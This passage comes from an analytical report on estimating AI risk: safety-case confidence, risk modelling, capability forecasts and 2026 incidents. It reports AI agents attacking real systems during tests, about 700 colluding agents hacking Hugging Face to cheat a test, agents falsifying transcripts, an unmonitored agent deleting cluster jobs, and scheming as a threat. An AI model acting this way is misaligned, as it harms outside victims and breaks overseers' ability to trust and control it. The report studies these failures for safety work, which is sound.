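The remaining doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, although every row uses the same three confidences (the third row also needs two conditional probabilities). How the confidences are combined therefore matters more than whether a sub-claim deserves 85% or 90%.

The new approach gives a clear answer for the shutdown example. Each step's probability is conditional on the step before it, so multiplying the probabilities is exactly right.

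The method works less well when assessors doubt that the pieces of evidence are independent. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. The assessors are only 90% sure that they are, so the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. This calculation gives no credit to either result if the two are not independent. If the testing result would still stand in that case, the answer should be about 99% (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%).

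### Counterexamples from NASA

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for this kind of calculation. The two NASA researchers reworked the inventors' own examples and found implausible results for nine of the methods. They had no worked example to test for two of the other three.

One method rated the argument for a system with 21 hazards at 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then replaced good evidence about one hazard with almost worthless evidence, and the rating fell only to 0.77. Next they relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, and the rating fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. With another method, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell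 from 90% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using their method would never reach the calculation in such cases, because they would already have rejected an argument with a sub-claim that nobody believes. This is a fair answer to the most extreme examples. But Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that inventors offer a plausible illustration instead of evidence that a method works. They wanted to know whether different assessors get similar results, whether different sound arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer more worked examples, which can't answer these questions.

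Agreement between assessors would not be enough either. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method which always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. They also found no trustworthy source for the inputs and shared Gold's worry about false precision.

### Modelling the routes to harm

Probabilistic risk assessment starts from possible accidents instead of claims. Analysts trace the chain of events that leads to each accident, estimate the chance of each step and add up the results. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have used this method for decades, often with failure rates for individual pumps, valves and switches.

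In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why probabilistic risk assessment needs changes. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways that no diagram shows. In their version, assessors examine a model's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields and what it can act on, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their reasons. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

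The uncertainty in these bands multiplies along a chain of steps. If a route to disaster has five steps and assessors know each probability only to within a factor of ten, they know the probability of the whole route only to within a factor of 100,000. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, which might narrow the likely range to about a factor of 100.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built models of this kind for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a scenario with six steps, which amount to

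yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × damage per successful attack,

where each p is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. With invented figures, 100 groups that each make ten attempts a year, with chances of 50%, 40% and 10% at the three stages, would succeed 20 times. At $1 million per success, they would do $20 million of damage. If AI raised each of the three chances by half, the damage would more than triple, to $67.5 million. A developer that looked at one stage at a time could easily miss an increase of that size.

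There is little historical data for such estimates, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts and a modified Delphi process. Analysts fit a probability distribution to the estimates for each step, then sample from the distributions many times to get a range of outcomes rather than a single figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares harm with and without AI, using panels of humans and of language models, and calculates how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. The steps in these models form a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains why such networks are appealing for cyber risk, where data are scarce and one attack can spread through many connected systems.

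Disagreement between experts can still change the result enormously. If one expert's figure is three times another's for each of the six steps, their overall probabilities differ by a factor of 729. The result also depends on how analysts combine the estimates. When one expert says one in 100 and another says one in a million, the ordinary average is about one in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is one in 10,000. Neither expert believes either figure, but the ordinary average is close to the more pessimistic estimate, while the geometric mean is a factor of 100 from both.

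Disagreement between experts may be informative. In the experiment by Barrett and colleagues, the language-model panel disagreed more on the questions it got wrong, although with 100 questions the pattern could have been due to chance. A Delphi process that pushes its panel towards consensus may hide some of this information.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A chain of estimates can also be wrong as a whole, because it leaves out a route to harm or rests on a false assumption. The formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg allows for this. If an argument puts a risk at one in a million, has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 100 when it is flawed, then

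total risk = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The possible flaw accounts for 99% of that total. A better model that lowered the calculated risk to one in ten million would make almost no difference, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same correction for safety cases. If the risk is one in 100 when the argument is flawed, a developer that wants a total risk of about one in a million must be at least 99.99% confident in its argument. If the argument has five independent sub-claims, the developer needs 99.998% confidence in each. No AI developer has evidence about its models' behavior that is good enough to support that.

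A separate safeguard is a more realistic way to lower the total risk. If it cuts the risk when the argument is flawed from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the total in the first example falls from one in 10,000 to one in 500,000. This benefit depends on the safeguard still working when the argument is flawed. A monitor might fail too if it relies on the same mistaken idea of how a model would misbehave.

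The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. By definition, the argument provides no evidence about that risk, so assessors have to rely on a general view of how dangerous such systems are.

### Ruling out a scheming model

Ryan Greenblatt, who led the study of password-locked models, used rough probabilities to ask whether any developer could make a strong safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts. He treated a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime as acceptable, and assumed the company builds such AI within four years. His main worry is scheming, also called deceptive misalignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

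If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his probability of scheming to about 3%. He put the chance of such favourable evidence at perhaps 15%. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 3% counts as "very unlikely", but it is twelve times his limit. He therefore thinks the developer would need further evidence that favours safety by about 13 to 1.

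That evidence could show that the model isn't scheming, or that monitoring and restrictions would prevent a catastrophe even if it were. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that such controls couldn't feasibly reduce the risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a 0.3% risk, slightly above the limit. A fourfold reduction, which he thought had a 25% chance of being infeasible, would leave 0.75%.

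These are Greenblatt's own judgements, and he offers no data to derive the 3% from. But it is easy to check how a different estimate would change the result. Somebody four times as optimistic would start from 0.75% and need only a threefold reduction, which controls might well provide. Greenblatt thinks that even experts two to four times as optimistic as he is would not expect to rule out scheming with confidence. A critic can therefore accept his reasoning but dispute the 3%, or argue that controls would work better than he expects.

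### Are rough numbers worth having?

Most practitioners doubt that it can. In interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, which Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. The example against numbers is Challenger, where managers trusted reassuring figures.

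A calculation can be useful even when its inputs are invented. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small Bayesian network for software testing with probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air". In it, a faulty program passed its tests 33% of the time, largely because the standard for judging the results was unreliable. When they required a check on the specification behind that standard before testing, the figure fell to 13%. Neither percentage describes a real program, but the exercise showed that the standard needed attention. A developer could use the same method to examine the automated judges that grade its models.

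Publishing the inputs and the formula along with the total is useful because reviewers can reach the same total for different reasons. For example, two reviewers might both put the risk from a model at about one in 10,000. One thinks the safety argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, with a risk of one in 100 if it is. The other thinks a flaw is 10% likely but would bring a risk of only one in 1,000. The first reviewer has more reason to ask for a backup safeguard, and the second has more reason to ask for a better argument.

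## How accurate were past forecasts of AI capabilities?

Most published forecasts of AI capabilities have underestimated the pace of progress, at least on tasks with answers that are easy to check. In 2022, a panel of forecasters with good track records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Some well-known forecasts overestimated the pace, and many others were about right.

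The accuracy of past forecasts matters because safety arguments have to make claims about the future. A developer that tests its models for a dangerous ability in March and again in September assumes that nothing it builds in between will gain that ability. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind AI evaluations, including that forecasts based on the tests are accurate enough to rely on. It also warns that AI may become dangerous after too few generations for anyone to have built up a track record of forecasts.

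### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions, or experts in a relevant field. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that four of these questions concerned AI results that surprised both groups. Three were scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was a result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

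The table also gives each group's Brier penalty. All four results happened, so each outcome is coded as 1 and the penalty is (1 − p)², where p is the stated probability. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, so their penalty is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Penalty | Experts' probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
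| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.819 | 24.6% | 0.584 |

Someone who said 50% every time would have had an average penalty of 0.25, but that comparison is unfair to the forecasters because the probabilities for the three tests refer to the scores that models eventually reached, which nobody knew in 2022. If each probability is the chance a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities would be spread evenly between zero and 100%, because high and low results would surprise them equally often. Their average penalty would be one third, and both groups did much worse than that.

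If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% in only about 1 in 1,000 such sets, and as low as the experts' 24.6% in about 1 in 25. But the same advances in language models raised all four results, so they were far from independent, and the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to four.

Across the whole set of questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. The typical member of each group did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to match both rules and perhaps beat the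 no-change rule.

Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. So the superforecasters did not simply assume that all technology moves slowly.

### Matching the virologists

In 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory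 troubleshooting.

The experts had expected models to take longer to match a strong team of virologists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an average of 22.1% for specialists, and outscored 94% of the individual virologists. Matching a strong team is harder than beating individuals, but a model that scored about twice the expert average was clearly not many years away from doing so.

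Nobody can yet say whether 0.3% or 1.5% was a good estimate of the risk. But the experts misjudged when models would gain the listed abilities, and that error alone would have undermined a safety case. A developer that quoted the 0.3% would have been using a figure that the same experts would have raised to 1.5% once models had those abilities.

Forecasters can record in advance what would change their minds. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 superforecasters and experts about a randomised trial, run by a group called Active Site, of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The survey asked them to predict the trial's results and say how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. A safety case could do the same for its main assumptions.

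### METR's six-month projection

In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that models OpenAI developed over the next six months were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to survive and spread on their own outside human control. This judgment applied only if existing trends continued.

METR put this model's 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To find how high OpenAI's models might get, METR took three steps:

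1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and one plausible starting horizon.
2. It extended each sample into the future, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had used equally capable models internally before this one came out.
3. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5% of the samples stayed below.

This gave an upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought that most other methods would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too little for either danger.

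The next two OpenAI models that METR measured, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both had horizons of just under six hours, less than half the limit. This only mildly supports the method, since a limit set at the 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40. The limit also applied only to OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so another developer may already have passed METR's April limit for OpenAI.

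Changes to METR's tests make the projection harder to check. METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, though its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. In May, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its public tests could not have reliably shown whether an OpenAI model passed 20 hours that spring. The projection also covered models that OpenAI had not released, which outsiders had no way to measure.

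The claim about tenfold acceleration has so far held up for longer than the six months it covered. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a heavily redacted METR study suggested in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The pace of progress and the speed of individual researchers are different measures, but twofold is far less than tenfold. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

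Models passed 20 hours without causing the danger that METR was watching for. METR had allowed for this by treating test scores as a rough ceiling on real usefulness, and the latest results suggest why that helped. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. But a developer can't count on the same gap between test scores and real usefulness in hacking, where success is easier to check and test scores may be a closer guide to real ability.

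### Forecasts that were too fast

Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August (Greenblatt, 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon's doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, but there was no sudden jump.

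*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, also forecast progress that was too fast on some measures. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, one commenter said that it expected a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. Another commenter said that one of its curves reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes.

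Forecasts of METR's time horizons are the easiest to compare because they concern one quantity. Two more forecasts appear in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and in a panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* (one curve) | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
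| 2025 | Greenblatt (a scenario, with no probability) | 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | METR (97.5th percentile) | 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI by April 2026 | Just under 6 hours in February |
| January 2026 | Cotra (median; 20th to 80th percentile 15 to 40 hours) | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week in November |
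| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |

Cotra gave up on the January forecast after seven weeks, once Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess may be too high. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and horizons double every 3.6 months as Faisal reports, the horizon will be only about 52 hours at the end of December. The top of Cotra's original range therefore looks closer than the revision, though the comparison is rough because METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

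*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that three researchers connected with *AI 2027* moved their forecasts of human-level AI later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. A safety case that uses the most recent forecast may therefore be relying on a reaction to the newest model.

### Which way the errors run

The forecasting errors that matter most for safety have usually been underestimates of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a useful check because it covers forecasts that are not well-known failures. The median forecasts for 2025 were about right for machine-learning engineering and difficult mathematics, and fairly close for using a computer and fixing software. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill and the test most relevant to a dangerous ability, where the median was 20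 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others expected developers to hold back high scores.

The errors have also differed in size. *AI 2027* projected an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so the scenario was early by perhaps half a year. The institute's 2026 panel may be late by much more. Its median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from its May level, it will reach eight hours by about October 2026. This extrapolation assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, as it has in the past. If it is roughly right, the median expert's forecast, made that spring, was about three years too late.

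The panel is the best current guide to informed opinion. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. Assuming that AI will outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work this century, at no more than five times the cost, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' middle range is wide, from 2039 to 2065. A developer should hesitate to cite the 2050 figure as evidence that a narrower ability is far off, because a model could become dangerous at hacking or virology long before it could do every office job.

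Memorable misses can make forecasters look worse than they are. Someone who correctly gives a 2.3% chance to each of 40 independent events has a 61% chance of seeing at least one happen, and people will quote that one. The Olympiad result would prove little on its own. It is stronger evidence when combined with the forecasts of the three test scores, which erred in the same direction, and the virology forecast, which came from a different study. Selection can also make forecasters seem to overestimate progress, since critics can easily attack a forecast of rapid progress that fails to come true by August, even if it comes true the following spring.

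The tournament gives developers little reason to pick a few people with good forecasting records and trust their judgement about everything else. Superforecasters had earned their title through accurate predictions, but they did worse than the experts on all four AI results. The correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and views of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the record gives no reason to prefer either the people who think a catastrophe is unlikely or those who think it likely.

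### Setting a margin and an expiry date

A developer can turn a capability trend into an expiry date with a short calculation:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon) − head start.

The head start is how long the developer may use a stronger model internally before the next round of tests. If a model has a horizon of five hours and the developer considers 40 hours dangerous, the model is three doublings away from that level.

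| Assumptions | Months left |
|---|---|
| Horizons double every seven months | 21 |
| They double every 3.6 months | 10.8 |
| They double every 3.6 months, and the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one | 6.5 |
| As above, with a head start of two months | 4.5 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR's horizons depend on how long people take to do each task, which varies from person to person. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. In this example, the possible error amounts to about four months for the developer, so a claim that relies on the measured horizon needs a margin of at least four months.

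The trend is also less regular than a constant doubling time implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate that includes progress over the easier range could be too high for today's models. Developers should check how much the forecast date changes when they leave out older models.

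Since individual forecasters in the tournament could not beat simple rules, the trend should be the starting point and expert opinion a reason to adjust it. It would be prudent to move the expiry date earlier more readily than later. If the date is too early, the developer has to run another round of tests, but if it is too late, a dangerous model goes without the safeguards it needs.

Setting a calendar date cannot guard against every way the assumption could fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways. First, the gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so the ability appears before the next scheduled test. More frequent tests would help in this case. Second, the ability may appear together with the warning sign or without it, in which case even frequent testing for the sign would give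 no advance warning.

A capability claim should therefore also list events that would make it expire early. METR named two that would make its projection unreliable: an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and a particularly large increase in computing power. A developer could also list the discovery of a new way to elicit more capability from an existing model, or a jump on a warning test that is larger than the forecast allowed.

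Saturation of the test also belongs on the list. A developer that claims a horizon below 20 hours can't renew the claim with a test that is unreliable above 16 hours. Once the upper end of a model's confidence interval passes the test's limit, the claim should lapse until somebody builds a test that can measure longer horizons.

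## What have incidents shown about earlier low-risk ratings?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised two of its February risk ratings from "very low" to "low". One had already been wrong when Anthropic published it, because filters against biological weapons had been off for about 50,000 people. Anthropic raised the other after newer models attacked real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's systems that summer, but it is hard to find a published probability that the attack contradicts.

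None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so none tests a rating directly. But they gave people new facts about the models and safeguards behind the ratings. We can tell a mistaken rating from an outdated one by checking whether those facts were already true when the rating was published.

### Biological filters that were off

Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block help with biological weapons. It relied heavily on them in its February report when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It listed the people who could use its models without the filters: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. In a footnote, it predicted that the filters would rarely be down.

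The February list left out the contractors who give human feedback on the models. The Next Web, citing the August document, reported that the filters did not run on any of these contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, almost five times as many as the commercial users on the list, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

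The gap had existed for nine months when Anthropic published the February rating, so the rating was wrong from the start. Anthropic now puts the February risk at "low" and acknowledges that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Neither rating has a number, so outsiders can't tell how large the mistake was.

The February report rated four risks, and within six months a flaw that was already there had overturned one of the ratings. One in four is a very crude estimate of how often such a rating rests on a serious flaw, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 81%. This estimate is probably too high for ratings in general, because the report attracts attention partly for its error. But Anthropic wrote of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

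### What the search for misuse could have missed

The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had to search the stored conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could be put to both good and harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

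The red-teaming transcripts are a weak point because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous information, which makes a malicious one hard to identify. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If staff read 30 of 378 transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that no more than about 34 of the 378 are malicious.

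Sonnet 5 may also have failed to flag some dangerous conversations. If it catches half of them, it would miss all five of five dangerous conversations 3% of the time. If it catches one in ten, it would miss all of 28 about 5% of the time. These figures assume that each conversation has an independent chance of detection, but someone who worded every question innocently might avoid detection every time. Anthropic could estimate the catch rate by planting dangerous conversations among the real ones, including some with innocent wording.

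The search could also miss a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer, because it looked at what people wrote. It covered only transcripts that Anthropic had kept, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the eleven months, so short conversations could add up to a long project. Each person's total contact would be a better measure than the length of single conversations. In February Anthropic also said it was not confident that a single session would be too short to help.

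The search is good evidence against widespread misuse, but much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful attacker, which is the risk the rating mainly covers.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating although its arguments "likely still support" the lower one. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, and Mythos 5 wrote that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company".

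ai.rud.is attributes the change mainly to AISI's July test of Mythos 5. AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report, so the higher rating was a precaution and says little about how much riskier the models had become.

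Part of the explanation is that the models being rated had changed. The February rating was mainly about Opus 4.6, while the August one was about Mythos 5 and Model 2.

The attacks also fall outside the event that Anthropic rated in February, because these models attacked outsiders and the rating covered a model tampering with the organisation it works in. The attacks could still be precursors of something worse, and they exposed a weakness in the evidence. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its pre-release audits had not given it evidence of misalignment this severe. Audits of the same general kind had supported the February rating, so that rating deserved less confidence than it seemed to at the time, even if it was correct.

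### Three intrusions in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes the AISI incident from others in which its models had internet access by mistake. Mowshowitz describes those other incidents as an evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic's original statement, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says only that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", not that Claude had access in all of them.

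The review found three incidents, comprising six runs in which Claude broke into real systems. Four of those runs were against the same organisation and counted as one incident.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per run reviewed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Runs with an intrusion | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |

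The first row is safer to use because the four runs against one organisation were not independent. Both intervals account only for chance. If only 1,000 of the runs had a live connection, for example, the intrusion rate among them would be 0.6%, 141 times the rate in the second row. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because Anthropic had told the models to carry out a hacking exercise and had removed their usual cyber safeguards.

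The fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search missed and nobody found until August, brought the total to seven runs. It is the most directly relevant to the February rating because it involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before Anthropic published the rating.

METR (2026) endorsed the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6 in March, partly because the model had a clean record in public use. That record still stands because the January intrusion happened in a test, but the intrusion would have given METR and Anthropic a reason to look harder at how the model behaves when a task goes wrong. It doesn't show that the rating was mistaken. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the January incident was no worse than the other three, and it found no sign in any of the four that Claude had goals beyond its task or tried to avoid oversight.

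New analysis overturned some of what Anthropic said about the incidents in July. Anthropic had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had apparently believed the systems were simulated. It was also reassured that an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real.

In September Anthropic reported that when it reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, the attack usually continued, so the stop may have been luck. It also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 clearly wrote this in response to only about 1%. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It regretted using what Claude wrote to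 make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

Those July claims stood for about six weeks, until a deeper analysis of the same events showed they were wrong. This was the same type of mistake as the February biological rating, but Anthropic found it much sooner.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic began its review because of an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, and many of the agents involved had been given tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Activity leading up to the breach began in May, and the main attack ran from 8 to 13 July, according to Fortune's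 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored so they could cheat.

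The Hugging Face attack did not clearly refute any earlier probability claim. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities and include no probabilities. In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's models were unlikely to survive and spread outside human control, but that forecast covered a different event and only six months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot. The investigator's surprise suggests that at least one expert would have given such an attack a low probability beforehand, but there is no recorded forecast to score.

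The attack is more damaging to two assumptions that safety arguments often make. One is that separate runs are independent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and an analyst could count 700 failures among them or one. Because the agents shared information and coordinated their work, the usual formulas would give far too narrow an interval for the 700. The other assumption is that models have little chance to collude. In February Anthropic listed "limited opportunity for collusion" among its reasons for trusting its alignment tests. The attack gives developers who make this argument more reason to test it, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, since the agents were another company's and each of Anthropic's own intrusions involved a single copy of Claude.

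The other assumption is that transcripts record what happened. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, although only on a small scale. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Both problems affect any failure rate estimated by reading transcripts.

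### How the problems came to light

Routine monitoring did not raise the alarm in any of the following cases at Anthropic.

| Problem | Time before discovery | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work | Several weeks | A tip from outside |
| The first three intrusions | Up to about three months | OpenAI's disclosure |
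| The January intrusion | About seven months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| An unmonitored AI agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster | Not known | The deletion itself |

The victims didn't raise the alarm either. Of the three organisations in the first review, Anthropic had reached two by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A developer could truthfully have reported "no known incidents" in June, but that would have been almost no evidence that none had occurred.

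Stored transcripts made most of the later searches possible. The filters had failed to record anything, so Anthropic could look for misuse by contractors only because it had kept their conversations. It has no monitoring record for the agent that deleted the jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, according to ai.rud.is.

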